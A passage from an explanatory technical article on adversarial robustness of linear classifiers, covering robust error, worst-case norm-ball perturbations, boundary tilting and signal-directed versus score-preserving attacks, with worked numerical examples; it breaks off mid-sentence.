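# Attack direction and measured robust error in linear classifiers

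## Linear classifiers, perturbations and robust error

A linear classifier sorts inputs into two classes using a weighted sum. Each input is a vector x of d numbers, and the classifier has a weight vector w with one weight for each number. The input's score is the inner product w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …. The classifier assigns the input to class +1 if the score is positive and to class −1 if it is negative. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine both produce classifiers of this form.

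Small, deliberate changes to an input can make a classifier fail. In the best-known case, from a 2015 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, a neural network stopped recognising a panda in a photograph after changes so slight that people still saw a panda. Researchers measure this weakness by the robust error, which is the share of inputs that a classifier gets wrong after an adversary has changed each one within a fixed limit. For a deep network, finding the worst allowed change requires a search, which can miss it. For a linear classifier under the usual limits, a formula gives that change exactly, so researchers can derive how the robust error depends on the directions in which the adversary may move an input.

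### A picture in two dimensions

Suppose inputs have two coordinates, and a point's true class is +1 if it lies to the right of the vertical axis and −1 if it lies to the left. This labeling rule, called the ground truth, is linear with weight vector w* = (1, 0). The direction of w*, here horizontal, is called the signal direction.

A classifier trained on limited data rarely finds w* exactly. Suppose it learns w = (0.8, 0.6). Its decision hyperplane, the set of points with score zero, is the line through the origin at right angles to w, which runs from upper left to lower right instead of vertically. The learned rule and the true one disagree in the two wedges between this line and the vertical axis. The point (1, −2) is in one of them. Its true label is +1, but its score is 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4.

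The margin of an input is its score multiplied by its true label y, so it is positive when the prediction is right. Multiplying w by a positive number doesn't change any prediction. Because w has length 1 here, the absolute value of the margin is the input's Euclidean distance from the decision line. The point (1, 1) has margin 1.4, and (1, −2) has margin −0.4.

### What the adversary may do

A perturbation set T(x; ε) lists every input x′ that the adversary may put in place of x. The number ε is the budget, the largest perturbation allowed. In the notation of Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, adapted to a linear classifier, the robust error is

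Err(w; ε) = E [ max over x′ in T(x; ε) of 1{ sign(w·x′) ≠ y } ].

The term in braces is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, so the maximum is 1 if the classifier gets any allowed x′ wrong. The expectation E averages this maximum over the data distribution. The adversary knows w and chooses a separate perturbation for each input. At ε = 0 the set contains only x, so the formula gives the standard error, which is the error rate on unperturbed inputs.

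The most common sets are norm balls, which contain all x + δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The l2 norm is Euclidean length, the l-infinity norm is the largest absolute change to any one coordinate, and the l1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. Other sets may let an adversary move inputs only along one line, or only place a black square somewhere on an image. In *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024) use one number to set the strength of the attack and a matrix to set its shape, which allows larger changes in some directions than in others.

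Whether a point counts as a robust error depends on the set of allowed perturbations. For example, the point (1, −0.5) has label +1 and margin 0.5, and the adversary has a budget of 0.55. If the adversary can move the point only horizontally, the best push to the left reduces the margin by 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.44, and the prediction stays correct. If the adversary can move the point 0.55 in any direction, a push directly against w reduces the margin by the full 0.55, so the prediction flips and the point counts as a robust error.

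Budgets in different norms are not comparable either. In 1,000 dimensions, an l-infinity budget of 0.55 permits a perturbation of Euclidean length 0.55 × √1000, about 17. The amount by which a perturbation in each ball can reduce the margin depends on the dual norm of w. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, therefore includes the norm and radius in the definition of an adversarial example, but acknowledges that a norm ball does not fully capture what people see as similar.

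### Splitting the robust error

An input can count towards the robust error in two ways: the classifier may get it wrong before any attack, or the classifier may get it right and then fail under attack. Provided the adversary is free to leave an input alone, so that x itself belongs to T(x; ε), every input that starts out wrong stays in the count. The two groups do not overlap, and together they make up all the errors, hence

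robust error = standard error + boundary error,

where the boundary error is the share of inputs classified correctly at first and wrongly under attack. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, state this identity for norm balls, and the name comes from the fact that such inputs lie within reach of the decision boundary. Tanner and colleagues use the same split in their high-dimensional calculations, as does *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (2024). The proviso matters for some attacks on images. An adversary who has to cover part of every picture might turn a wrong prediction into a right one by accident, and the identity could then fail.

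Susceptibility is a different quantity that looks much like boundary error. It is the share of inputs whose prediction an attack can flip, whether or not the prediction was right at first. Clarysse and colleagues use it to read their experiments, through the inequality

robust error ≤ standard error + susceptibility.

The point (1, −2) shows why the sum is only an upper bound on the robust error. Its margin is −0.4, so it counts toward the standard error. A push of length 0.55 along w raises its score to +0.15 and flips the prediction to the correct class, so it also counts toward the susceptibility. The sum therefore includes the point twice, while the robust error includes it once. The four inputs below, two of them new, cover every case. All have label +1, and the adversary may move each by up to 0.55 in any direction.

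| Input | Margin | Standard error | Boundary error | Susceptibility | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.4 | no | no | no | no |
| (1, −0.5) | 0.5 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| (1, −2) | −0.4 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| (1, −3) | −1.0 | yes | no | no | yes |

On these four inputs the robust error is 3/4, while standard error and susceptibility add up to 1. The difference is the share of inputs that start out wrong and can flip. The table also shows that the robust error is at least as large as the standard error and at least as large as the susceptibility, since every susceptible input counts towards the robust error whether it starts out right or wrong. A classifier with standard error 0.3 and susceptibility 0.4 therefore has a robust error between 0.4 and 0.7. A fall in susceptibility alone is not enough to show that the robust error has fallen.

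### The Gaussian toy distribution

Clarysse and colleagues prove their results on a simple distribution that allows exact answers. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first coordinate of the input is y·r/2, so the two classes lie on parallel planes a distance r apart. The other d − 1 coordinates are independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and standard deviation σ, and contain no information about the label. The sign of the first coordinate always matches the label, so the ground truth is w* = e₁, the vector with a 1 in the first place and zeros elsewhere. The same results hold for a signal in any other direction, because the data can be rotated to align that direction with the first axis.

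The standard error of any linear classifier on this distribution takes one line. Split w into its signal weight w₁, taken to be positive, and the vector v of its remaining weights. The margin is then a Gaussian variable with mean w₁r/2 and standard deviation σ‖v‖₂, and the classifier errs when it falls below zero:

standard error = Φ( −w₁r / (2σ‖v‖₂) ),

with Φ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Only the ratio of signal weight to noise weight matters, apart from r and σ.

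The two-dimensional picture is the case d = 2, r = 2. With σ = 1, the tilted classifier (0.8, 0.6) has a standard error of Φ(−1.33), or 9.1%. Against an adversary who can move inputs by 0.55 in any direction, the classifier fails whenever the margin is below 0.55, so its robust error is 33.8%. The boundary error is the difference, 24.7%. The susceptibility is 32.6%, so the upper bound from the previous inequality is 41.7%, about eight points above the robust error.

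### Two meanings of "consistent"

Robust error compares the prediction at the perturbed input with the label of the original input. If the perturbation changes the true class, a classifier that labels the perturbed input correctly is therefore counted as wrong. Zhang and colleagues give an extreme example in which the interval from 0 to 1 is divided into cells of width ε with alternating labels. The rule that labels every point correctly has standard error 0 but robust error 1, because a step of size ε moves any point into a neighbouring cell. The rule that always predicts +1 has a lower robust error of 1/2, with standard error 1/2 and boundary error 0.

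In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sort the definitions in the literature by what they compare the prediction on the perturbed input with. Comparing it with the prediction on the original input gives susceptibility, and comparing it with the original input's true label gives the robust error as defined above. They prefer to compare it with the true label of the perturbed input, since only this guarantees that the classifier has made a mistake on that input. By this measure, the perfect rule in the alternating example scores 0. All three definitions agree when the classifier is correct on every original input and no allowed perturbation changes the true label.

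Many papers secure at least the condition on the true label by assumption, and call perturbations that respect the ground truth "consistent". The word has two meanings. For Clarysse and colleagues a perturbation set is consistent if every point in it has the same true label as the original. The ground truth then has the same error with and without the attack, which on noiseless data is zero. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, demand more: the ground-truth score w*·x must itself stay unchanged. For a linear ground truth this means w*·δ = 0, so the perturbation has to run at right angles to the signal. (Their definition also requires that the attack succeed in flipping the model's prediction, which is a separate matter.)

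A *label-preserving* attack leaves the true label unchanged, and a *score-preserving* attack leaves the ground-truth score unchanged. With noiseless labels, every score-preserving attack is label-preserving, but a label-preserving attack can change the score. For example, a small push along the signal from (1, −0.5) to (0.7, −0.5) keeps the true label at +1 but lowers the ground-truth score from 1 to 0.7. Moving the point to (1, −0.8) instead changes neither.

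The difference is large in practice. Clarysse and colleagues study signal-directed attacks, which on the toy distribution add a multiple β of e₁ with |β| ≤ ε. These attacks are label-preserving as long as ε < r/2, but none except the zero perturbation is score-preserving. Two papers can therefore both report results on "consistent" attacks and have no nonzero attack in common. Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues (2021), in *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise*, show how both meanings came into use. They define consistency by the unchanged label, then enforce it in linear models by allowing only perturbations orthogonal to the ground truth, a sufficient condition that is much stricter than the definition requires.

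Vilucchio and colleagues define two error measures for the stricter notion, which requires perturbations to preserve the score. Consistent robust error is the robust error when the adversary can use only score-preserving perturbations inside a norm ball. Consistent boundary error counts only inputs that the classifier got right before the perturbation. For noiseless labels and a given ball, the score-preserving robust error is at most the label-preserving one, which is at most the robust error over the whole ball, because the adversary has more perturbations to choose from at each step. The stricter notion has an advantage when labels are partly random, because an input then has no single true label to preserve, but an unchanged score still fixes the probability of each label.

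### Adversarial training and the max-margin classifier

Adversarial training fits a classifier to the worst perturbed version of each training input. It looks for the w that minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ max over x′ in T(xᵢ; ε_train) of L( y_i w·x′ ),

where n is the number of training samples and L is a smooth loss that falls as the margin grows, commonly the logistic loss L(z) = log(1 + e^(−z)). The smooth loss stands in for the plain count of errors, which is computationally intractable to minimise in general. The training budget need not equal the test budget, though common practice is to train with the same perturbation set that the evaluation will use. Setting ε_train = 0 gives standard training.

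When one hyperplane separates the two classes in the training set perfectly, many others usually do too. The max-margin classifier is the unit-length w that makes the smallest margin on the training set as large as possible. Its decision hyperplane runs down the middle of the widest gap between the classes. Gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the direction of this classifier, a standard result that Donhauser and colleagues also rely on. The counterpart for adversarial training is the robust max-margin classifier, which maximises the smallest margin that remains after the worst allowed perturbation of each training input.

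With few samples from the toy distribution, the max-margin classifier does not recover the ground truth. In one simulation, Clarysse and colleagues use d = 1,000 dimensions, n = 50 samples and separation r = 12. The 999 noise coordinates alone can separate this training set, with a smallest margin of about √(999/50), or 4.5, if σ = 1. In their formula for the max-margin direction, the ratio of signal weight to noise weight is r to twice that margin, here 12 to 9. After scaling to unit length, the signal has a weight of about 0.8 and the noise coordinates together about 0.6, the same tilt as in the two-dimensional picture.

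## Norm-bounded attacks and the exact drop in margin

For the tilted classifier w = (0.8, 0.6), an adversary who may push inputs by 0.55 in any direction can lower every margin by exactly 0.55. Hölder's inequality gives the corresponding drop for any norm ball. This drop and the distribution of the margins together determine the robust error.

### The worst perturbation in a norm ball

Adding δ to an input changes its margin from y w·x to y w·x + y w·δ. The second term does not contain x, so the adversary solves the same problem for every input of a class, which is to make y w·δ as negative as the budget allows. Hölder's inequality limits how far this can go. For any p ≥ 1, and q chosen so that 1/p + 1/q = 1,

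|w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖_q ‖δ‖_p.

An adversary with ‖δ‖_p ≤ ε therefore cannot lower the margin by more than ε‖w‖_q. Shi and Ding (2019), in *Understanding and Quantifying Adversarial Examples Existence in Linear Classification*, write out the perturbation that reaches this limit. With the label included, its coordinates are

δᵢ = −y ε sign(wᵢ) (|wᵢ| / ‖w‖_q)^(q−1).

Multiplying each δᵢ by wᵢ and summing gives w·δ = −yε‖w‖_q, and the lp norm of δ is exactly ε because (q − 1)p = q. Hence

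lowest margin within the ball = y w·x − ε‖w‖_q.

The lq norm is the dual of the lp norm. For an l-infinity ball q is 1, so the exponent q − 1 is zero and every coordinate with a nonzero weight moves by the full ε. For an l1 ball q is infinite. The bracket equals 1 for the largest weight and less than 1 for the others, so in the limit the whole budget goes to the largest coordinate. (If several weights tie for largest, the adversary can split the budget among them in any way.)

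An ellipsoidal ball contains every δ with δᵀM⁻¹δ ≤ ε², where M is a positive definite matrix with larger eigenvalues in the directions where the adversary can move inputs farther. Substituting δ = M^(1/2)u turns the ellipsoid into a Euclidean ball for u and the weight vector into M^(1/2)w, so the l2 result applies. In the table, M = diag(1, 4) lets the adversary move inputs twice as far vertically as horizontally.

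| Perturbation set | Worst perturbation of a +1 input | Drop in margin | Drop for w = (0.8, 0.6), ε = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|
| l-infinity ball | −ε sign(w) | ε‖w‖₁ | 0.77 |
| l2 ball | −ε w/‖w‖₂ | ε‖w‖₂ | 0.55 |
| l1 ball | ε on the largest weight's coordinate, against its sign | ε‖w‖_∞ | 0.44 |
| Ellipsoid | −ε Mw/√(wᵀMw) | ε√(wᵀMw) | 0.79 |

The perturbation in these formulas depends on the learned w, including any errors from training, and not on the ground truth w*. For the tilted classifier, the worst l2 perturbation of a +1 input is (−0.44, −0.33), whose second component changes a coordinate unrelated to the label. The worst l1 perturbation, (−0.55, 0), is along the signal only because the signal coordinate has the larger weight. With w = (0.6, 0.8), the l1 adversary would change only the other coordinate.

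The adversary can attack the whole data set with one vector, adding it to every +1 input and subtracting it from every −1 input without looking at the input. When pixel values are limited, the adversary cannot apply the same change to every image, since a black pixel cannot get darker. With more than two classes, the adversary also has to choose which wrong class to aim for.

### From distance to robust error

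The distance from a point to the decision hyperplane is the smallest budget that brings its score to zero. Since a budget ε moves the score by at most ε‖w‖_dual, where ‖w‖_dual is the dual norm of w, that distance is

|w·x| / ‖w‖_dual.

The point (1, −0.5), with margin 0.5, is 0.36 from the tilted classifier's line in the l-infinity norm, 0.5 in the l2 norm and 0.63 in the l1 norm. The robust error is the share of inputs that the classifier misclassifies before any attack, plus the share that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of the line.

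For Gaussian classes this share has a closed form. Suppose x = yμ + z, where μ is the mean of the +1 class and z is Gaussian noise with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. The margin is w·μ + y w·z, a Gaussian variable with mean w·μ and variance wᵀΣw. The attack subtracts the same constant from every margin, so the bell curve slides to the left without changing shape, and

robust error = Φ( −(w·μ − ε‖w‖_dual) / √(wᵀΣw) ).

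The toy distribution is the case where μ is (r/2)e₁ and the first coordinate has no noise. With r = 2 and σ = 1, the tilted classifier has a standard error of 9.1%. At ε = 0.55, its error rises to 27.4% under the l1 attack, 33.8% under the l2 attack (as before), 48.0% under the l-infinity attack and 49.5% under the ellipsoidal attack.

Shi and Ding also allow a bias term b, so that the score is w·x + b. The bias doesn't change the drop in margin, but it raises the average margin of one class and lowers that of the other. The robust error is then the average of two terms, one with w·μ + b and the other with w·μ − b. They checked the l2 version by simulation in 361 dimensions. For each setting they did 1,000 runs, each time training a linear support vector machine (SVM) on 4,000 samples and searching 1,000 test points for adversarial examples. The observed error rates were close to the values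 given by the formula at all three relative budgets tested.

### Dimension and comparable budgets

Let w have d equal weights of 1/√d, so that its Euclidean length is 1. An l-infinity budget of ε can move the score by at most ε√d, an l2 budget by ε, and an l1 budget by ε/√d. A perturbation of Euclidean length ε in a random direction raises the margin half the time, and its average effect is zero. Its typical effect is about ε/√d, because the inner product of a fixed unit vector with a random one has standard deviation 1/√d. For a 28-by-28-pixel image, d is 784 and √d is 28, so the worst l2 perturbation moves the score about 28 times as far as a typical random one of the same length.

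The random-direction result holds for any unit-length w. For Gaussian noise, *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (2018) compares the size at which noise flips a linear classifier's decision with the worst-case l2 distance. The ratio of the first to the second is ‖w‖₂/‖√Σw‖₂, up to factors that do not depend on w, where Σ is the covariance of the noise. For noise with variance 1/d in each coordinate, which has length about 1, the ratio is √d. An input can therefore be very near the boundary and still keep its predicted class under almost all random noise.

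The drop in margin under an l-infinity attack, by contrast, depends on how w spreads its weight. The l1 norm of a vector lies between its l2 norm and √d times its l2 norm. The two norms are equal when w has a single nonzero weight, and extra coordinates then don't help the adversary. Most learned classifiers are closer to the upper bound. The max-margin classifier from the 1,000-dimensional toy example, with 0.8 on the signal and 0.6 spread over the noise, has an l1 norm of about 16, of which the signal contributes 0.8. The l-infinity attack therefore gets about 5% of its effect from the signal, compared with 64% for the l2 attack.

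At equal ε, the l-infinity attack is at least as strong as the l2 attack because the l-infinity ball contains the l2 ball. This does little to show which kind of robustness is harder to achieve. One way to put the budgets on a common scale is to match lengths. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, gives an l2 adversary a budget of ε√d, the length of a perturbation that changes every coordinate by ε. Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, let the length of μ tend to 1 and instead shrink the l-infinity budget to ε/√d, so that the drop in margin cannot exceed ε‖w‖₂ for any d.

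Shi and Ding instead measure the budget relative to the noise already in the data, reasoning that a perturbation smaller than the noise is hard to notice. Gaussian noise has an average lp norm of order d^(1/p)σ for finite p and √(log d)·σ for l-infinity. When the budget is a fixed fraction of this norm, a linear classifier can have a low robust error only if the signal-to-noise ratio ‖μ‖₂/σ is large enough. The required ratio is at least of order √d for p between 1 and 2, but only of order √(log d) for l-infinity. On this scale the l-infinity attack is the easiest to withstand, which reverses the ranking at equal ε.

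Their l-infinity figure is a lower bound, though, and it requires a signal concentrated in a few coordinates. If the signal is spread evenly over all d coordinates, the required ratio is larger by another factor of √d, because the l-infinity norm of μ is then √d times smaller than its Euclidean norm. Once ε reaches ‖μ‖ in the attack's norm, the adversary can cancel the class mean, and the Gaussian formula gives every linear classifier a robust error of at least one half. Comparing these two quantities is thus a useful first check on whether a budget is reasonable.

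### The linear account of adversarial examples

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed adversarial examples to linearity. The usual explanations at the time were the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks and overfitting. Their argument starts from the precision of digital images, which often use 8 bits per pixel and so discard anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. A sensible classifier should ignore changes below that precision, but in a linear model these changes add up. If w has n weights with average magnitude m, the perturbation ε sign(w) moves the score by εmn, which grows with n while the change to each pixel stays at ε.

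In "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy trained logistic regression to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 pixel images of handwritten digits with brightness from 0 to 1. Changing each pixel by 0.25 in the direction given by the sign of its weight raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For neural networks, they replaced the weights with the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and called this the fast gradient sign method. The method is exact for logistic regression and approximate for nonlinear models.

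A change of 0.25 in every pixel has a Euclidean length of 7, but much of that change barely affects the margin. *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (2018) revisits the same task and points to a noisy border of pixels whose weights are close to zero. The sign attack changes these pixels as much as any others. The l2 attack, which perturbs the image along the gradient itself, produced nearly the same error rate with less distortion.

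Goodfellow and colleagues also include the worst-case attack in the training objective. For logistic regression, the loss on an attacked input is log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − margin)). (The paper's formula also multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by the label, which gives the right sign only for +1 inputs.) The ε‖w‖₁ term resembles an l1 penalty on the weights, but it is inside the loss, so its effect can fade once the classifier is confident on the training inputs, whereas an ordinary l1 penalty keeps pushing the weights toward zero however large the margins are.

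The linear account explained why a single perturbation can work on many different images. Under this account, the direction of the perturbation matters far more than the starting point, whereas one would not expect such a perturbation if adversarial examples came from small pockets scattered through the input space. The account also suggested that adversarial examples transfer between models because models trained on the same task learn similar weights. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits against a deep network and gave them to two shallow models. On digits that both the network and the shallow model misclassified, a linear softmax classifier chose the network's wrong class 84.6% of the time. A radial basis function model, which responds only near fixed centres and so is far from linear, did so 54.3% of the time. They conceded that linearity did not account for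 every transferred mistake.

### Boundary tilting

In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) first objected to the argument from dimension, on the grounds that the change in score and the score itself both grow with the number of pixels, so their ratio can stay the same. They used interpolation to enlarge the MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels, about fifty times as many dimensions, then added a little noise at both sizes and trained a linear SVM on each. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. The l2 budget that made them misclassify 99% of the test digits was 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both budgets correspond to a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, so the added dimensions did not make the attack easier.

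In the Gaussian formula, interpolation increases w·μ and ε‖w‖_dual together because it copies the signal into the new pixels. If the new coordinates contain no signal, a classifier trained on limited data will still give them some weight, which increases the dual norm but adds nothing to w·μ. The objection therefore refutes the claim that high dimension is sufficient for adversarial examples, but it does not refute the √d gap between worst-case and random perturbations.

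Tanay and Griffin's second objection was a pair of image classes for which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples in any interesting sense. Each image is 100 by 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class gave the left half weights near zero and the right half nearly equal weights. The attack on this classifier turns the right half grey and then the other class's colour, so a person would also change how they label the image. Linearity alone is not enough to predict which problems will behave like this and which like the panda. They added that the perturbations that fool linear models on MNIST are plainly visible and look roughly like the average 3 minus the average 7, whereas those that fool deep networks on photographs look like faint static.

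Their own explanation is geometric and takes as its baseline the nearest centroid classifier, whose weight vector points from one class mean to the other. They measure the strength of adversarial examples by the angle between w and that vector, assuming the boundary passes near the midpoint between the means. If the boundary tilts towards a direction in which the data hardly vary, it ends up close to all the inputs, but few change sides because few lie far enough out along that direction. When the variance in the tilting direction is a millionth of the variance perpendicular to it, a tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes the classification of only 0.2% of Gaussian data.

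The robust error formula shows that two classifiers with nearly the same standard error can have very different robust errors. When μ = (1, 0) and the variance is 1 in the first coordinate and 0.0001 in the second, the classifier w = (1, 0) has a standard error of 15.9% and, against an l2 budget of 0.3, a robust error of 24.2%. Tilting it to w = (1, 5) leaves the standard error at 15.9% but raises the robust error to 70.2%, because the dual norm grows about fivefold while the average margin stays the same.

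Such tilting occurs in practice when training overfits. On the original MNIST task, Tanay and Griffin varied the SVM's regularisation, which limits how closely the classifier can fit individual training images. The weight vector was 4 degrees from the nearest-centroid direction with the strongest regularisation and reached 83 degrees with weak regularisation. Tilting reduced the test error up to an intermediate angle, beyond which the SVM was using low-variance directions to fit peculiarities of the training set.

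Regularisation only partly solved the problem. When they rescaled each pixel by its variability before training, the test error fell to 1.2%, but the weight vector was still about 86 degrees from the baseline and depended heavily on a few pixels at the edge of the image. They guessed that adversarial examples for deep networks come from a nonlinear version of the same overfitting, but had no experiments on deep networks to support this.

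*Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training removes tilting along low-variance directions. For Gaussian classes, *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (2020) shows that the most robust classifier is the ordinary optimal classifier for a different problem, in which the adversary has already shifted the class means. For an l2 budget, Kumano gives this classifier's direction as (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, where τ is zero without an attack and grows with the budget. Adding τ to every variance cuts the weights most sharply where the variance is small. As the budget approaches ‖μ‖₂, the direction approaches μ, the direction of the nearest centroid classifier.

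If the low-variance direction carries some real signal, the most robust classifier has a higher standard error than the most accurate one. Let μ = (1, 0.05), with variances 1 and 0.01. The most accurate classifier has weights in the ratio 1 to 5, a standard error of 13.2% and a robust error of 59.9% at a budget of 0.3. The most robust one has weights in the ratio 1 to 0.17, a standard error of 15.7% and a robust error of 24.1%. These figures assume that the learner knows μ and Σ exactly. They support the conjecture for an ideal classifier but do not show what adversarial training does with a limited sample.

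## Attacks along the signal and across it

An adversary who can move inputs in any direction within a ball of radius ε lowers every margin by ε times the dual norm of w. Forbidding some directions doesn't change the classifier or its clean margins, and it can reduce this drop but not increase it. The size of the reduction depends on how w is oriented relative to the ground truth w*. The weight vector w is the sum of w_∥, which lies along the signal direction, and w_⊥, which is perpendicular to it.

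### The two margin drops

Let u = w*/‖w*‖₂ be the unit vector in the signal direction. A signal-directed attack adds βu to the input, with |β| ≤ ε, and so changes the margin by yβ(w·u). The adversary does best by spending the whole budget, hence

drop under a signal-directed attack = ε|w·u| = ε‖w_∥‖₂.

A score-preserving attack has to satisfy w*·δ = 0. Subtracting any multiple of w* from w then makes no difference to the change in score, because w·δ = (w − νw*)·δ for every number ν. Hölder's inequality applies to each of these versions, so |w·δ| ≤ ε‖w − νw*‖_q whatever ν is, and the tightest limit comes from the ν that makes the norm smallest. Convex duality guarantees that some allowed perturbation reaches that limit. Therefore

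drop under a score-preserving attack = ε · min over ν of ‖w − νw*‖_q.

The minimum is the dual-norm distance from w to the line through the origin and w*. For an l2 ball, the nearest point on the line is w_∥, so the drop is ε‖w_⊥‖₂ and the worst perturbation of a +1 input is −εw_⊥/‖w_⊥‖₂. If θ is the angle between w and the line, the signal-directed drop is ε‖w‖₂cos θ and the score-preserving drop is ε‖w‖₂sin θ. The squares of these two drops sum to the square of the unrestricted l2 drop.

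For other norms, the formula is simplest when the signal occupies a single coordinate. The minimum is then the dual norm of the weights on the other coordinates. Donhauser and colleagues study l-infinity attacks on such a signal and get a drop of ε times the l1 norm of w_⊥.

If the signal is spread over several coordinates, the dual norm of w_⊥ can overstate the drop. For example, with w* = (1, 1, 1), w = (3, 1, 1) and an l-infinity budget, w_⊥ = (4/3, −2/3, −2/3) has an l1 norm of 8/3. A drop of 8ε/3 would require the perturbation ε(1, −1, −1), but its coordinates don't sum to zero, so it changes the ground-truth score. The best allowed perturbation, ε(1, −1, 0), changes the score by 2ε, as the formula gives at ν = 1.

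### An example with 101 coordinates

The following example was calculated for this reference and is not a published experiment. Inputs have 101 coordinates. The first is +3 for one class and −3 for the other, and the remaining 100 are independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The classifier has a weight of 0.8 on the first coordinate and 0.06 on each of the others, so w_⊥ has length 0.06 × √100 = 0.6 and w has length 1. This is the tilted classifier again, with its noise weight spread over 100 coordinates.

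The margin is Gaussian with mean 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and standard deviation 0.6. An attack that lowers every margin by D produces a robust error of Φ(−(2.4 − D)/0.6).

| Attack | Budget | Drop in margin | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.003% |
| One push in a random direction | 2 | typically ±0.2 | 0.007% |
| l2, score-preserving | 2 | 1.2 | 2.3% |
| Signal-directed | 2 | 1.6 | 9.1% |
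| l2, unrestricted | 2 | 2.0 | 25% |
| l1, score-preserving | 2 | 0.12 | 0.007% |
| l1, unrestricted | 2 | 1.6 | 9.1% |
| l-infinity, score-preserving | 0.25 | 1.5 | 6.7% |
| l-infinity, unrestricted | 0.25 | 1.7 | 12% |

The entry for the random push is the error rate after adding one random vector of length 2 to each input, rather than a worst-case error. It is included for scale and hardly differs from the error rate without an attack. In a similar comparison for a toy problem, *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) finds that in 2,500 dimensions a linear classifier withstands uniform random noise at least 15 times as large as the adversarial noise that fools it.

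Without an attack, the average margin is 4 standard deviations above zero. The signal-directed attack moves the two classes from ±3 to ±1, which divides the margin by three, to 1.33. The score-preserving l2 attack leaves the classes in place and shifts the noise by 2 of its standard deviations, which reduces the margin from 4 to 2. The unrestricted attack does some of each and reduces the margin to 0.67. Gaussian tail probability grows quickly as the margin shrinks in this range, so the unrestricted attack produces more than twice as many errors as the two restricted attacks combined.

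A smaller drop does not imply a smaller robust error when the classifier changes too. Suppose the weights are 0.6 on the signal and 0.08 on each noise coordinate. The signal-directed drop falls from 1.6 to 1.2, because the classifier relies less on the signal, but the average margin falls from 2.4 to 1.8 and the noise in the margin grows. The robust error under the signal-directed attack rises from 9.1% to 22.7%. (This is the beginning of the trouble with training against such attacks.)

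The l1 attack coincides with the signal-directed one here because the signal coordinate has the largest weight. Clarysse and colleagues use this kind of coincidence to extend their theorem on signal-directed training to small l1 balls. Their informal definition of a directed attack also allows for the l1 attack, since it requires that, for any model with low standard error, the adversarial example be close in direction to the one found against the ground truth. If the l1 adversary cannot move along the signal, its best attack changes a single noise coordinate with weight 0.06 and is almost useless.

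Under the l-infinity attack, the signal contributes only 0.2 of the 1.7 drop, so making the attack score-preserving only halves the error. An attack along the signal with the same limit of 0.25 per coordinate would produce an error of 0.012%. An l2 attack of length 2 therefore does more damage along the signal than across it, while an l-infinity attack of 0.25 per coordinate does far more damage across it. Which directions are more dangerous depends on the norm.

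### When a score-preserving attack exists

For a single input x, a score-preserving attack succeeds if the drop is at least as large as the distance of the score from zero. Vilucchio and colleagues state this as an existence condition. Writing D for the dual-norm distance from w to the line through w*, a perturbation of size at most ε flips the prediction at x and preserves the ground-truth score if and only if

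εD ≥ |w·x|.

At exact equality the score only reaches zero, which has probability zero for the Gaussian inputs below. The condition applies to any input distribution. The inputs that satisfy it form a slab around the decision hyperplane, and the slab gets thinner as w turns towards w*. For an unrestricted attack, ‖w‖_q replaces D in the condition, and the slab's thickness does not depend on the ground truth.

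If the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, the score w·x has standard deviation √(wᵀΣw), and the share of inputs with a score-preserving attack is

2Φ( εD / √(wᵀΣw) ) − 1.

The formula gives a susceptibility, not a robust error. In another of this reference's own examples, the 101 weights stay the same, but every coordinate is standard Gaussian and the label is the sign of the first. Many inputs now lie close to the true boundary, and the standard error is 20.5%. At an l2 budget of 0.5, D is 0.6 and the formula gives 23.6%. The attack makes a correct prediction wrong for about 14% of inputs and corrects a wrong one for about 10%.

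Because of the denominator √(wᵀΣw), robust error depends on the variance of the data as well as the angle. Vilucchio and colleagues compare two classifiers with equal alignment to the signal and equal orthogonal length. The first puts its orthogonal weight on high-variance directions, and the second puts it on low-variance ones. The second classifier's scores cluster more tightly around zero, so the attack can push more of its inputs across the boundary. Tanay and Griffin's boundaries, which tilt towards directions where the data hardly vary, are vulnerable for the same reason.

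They also find that for a fixed budget and a typical dense weight vector, the share of vulnerable inputs goes to 1 as the dimension d grows, unless the alignment is perfect. This is less alarming than it sounds because a fixed l2 budget is a fixed fraction of the whole input in their scaling, where each coordinate has variance 1/d and an input has Euclidean length about 1. To get intermediate error rates, they have to shrink the budget as d grows.

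### Converting one robust error into the other

Let ρ = D/‖w‖_q, the ratio of the score-preserving drop to the unrestricted drop. For l2 attacks ρ is sin θ. Vilucchio and colleagues show that

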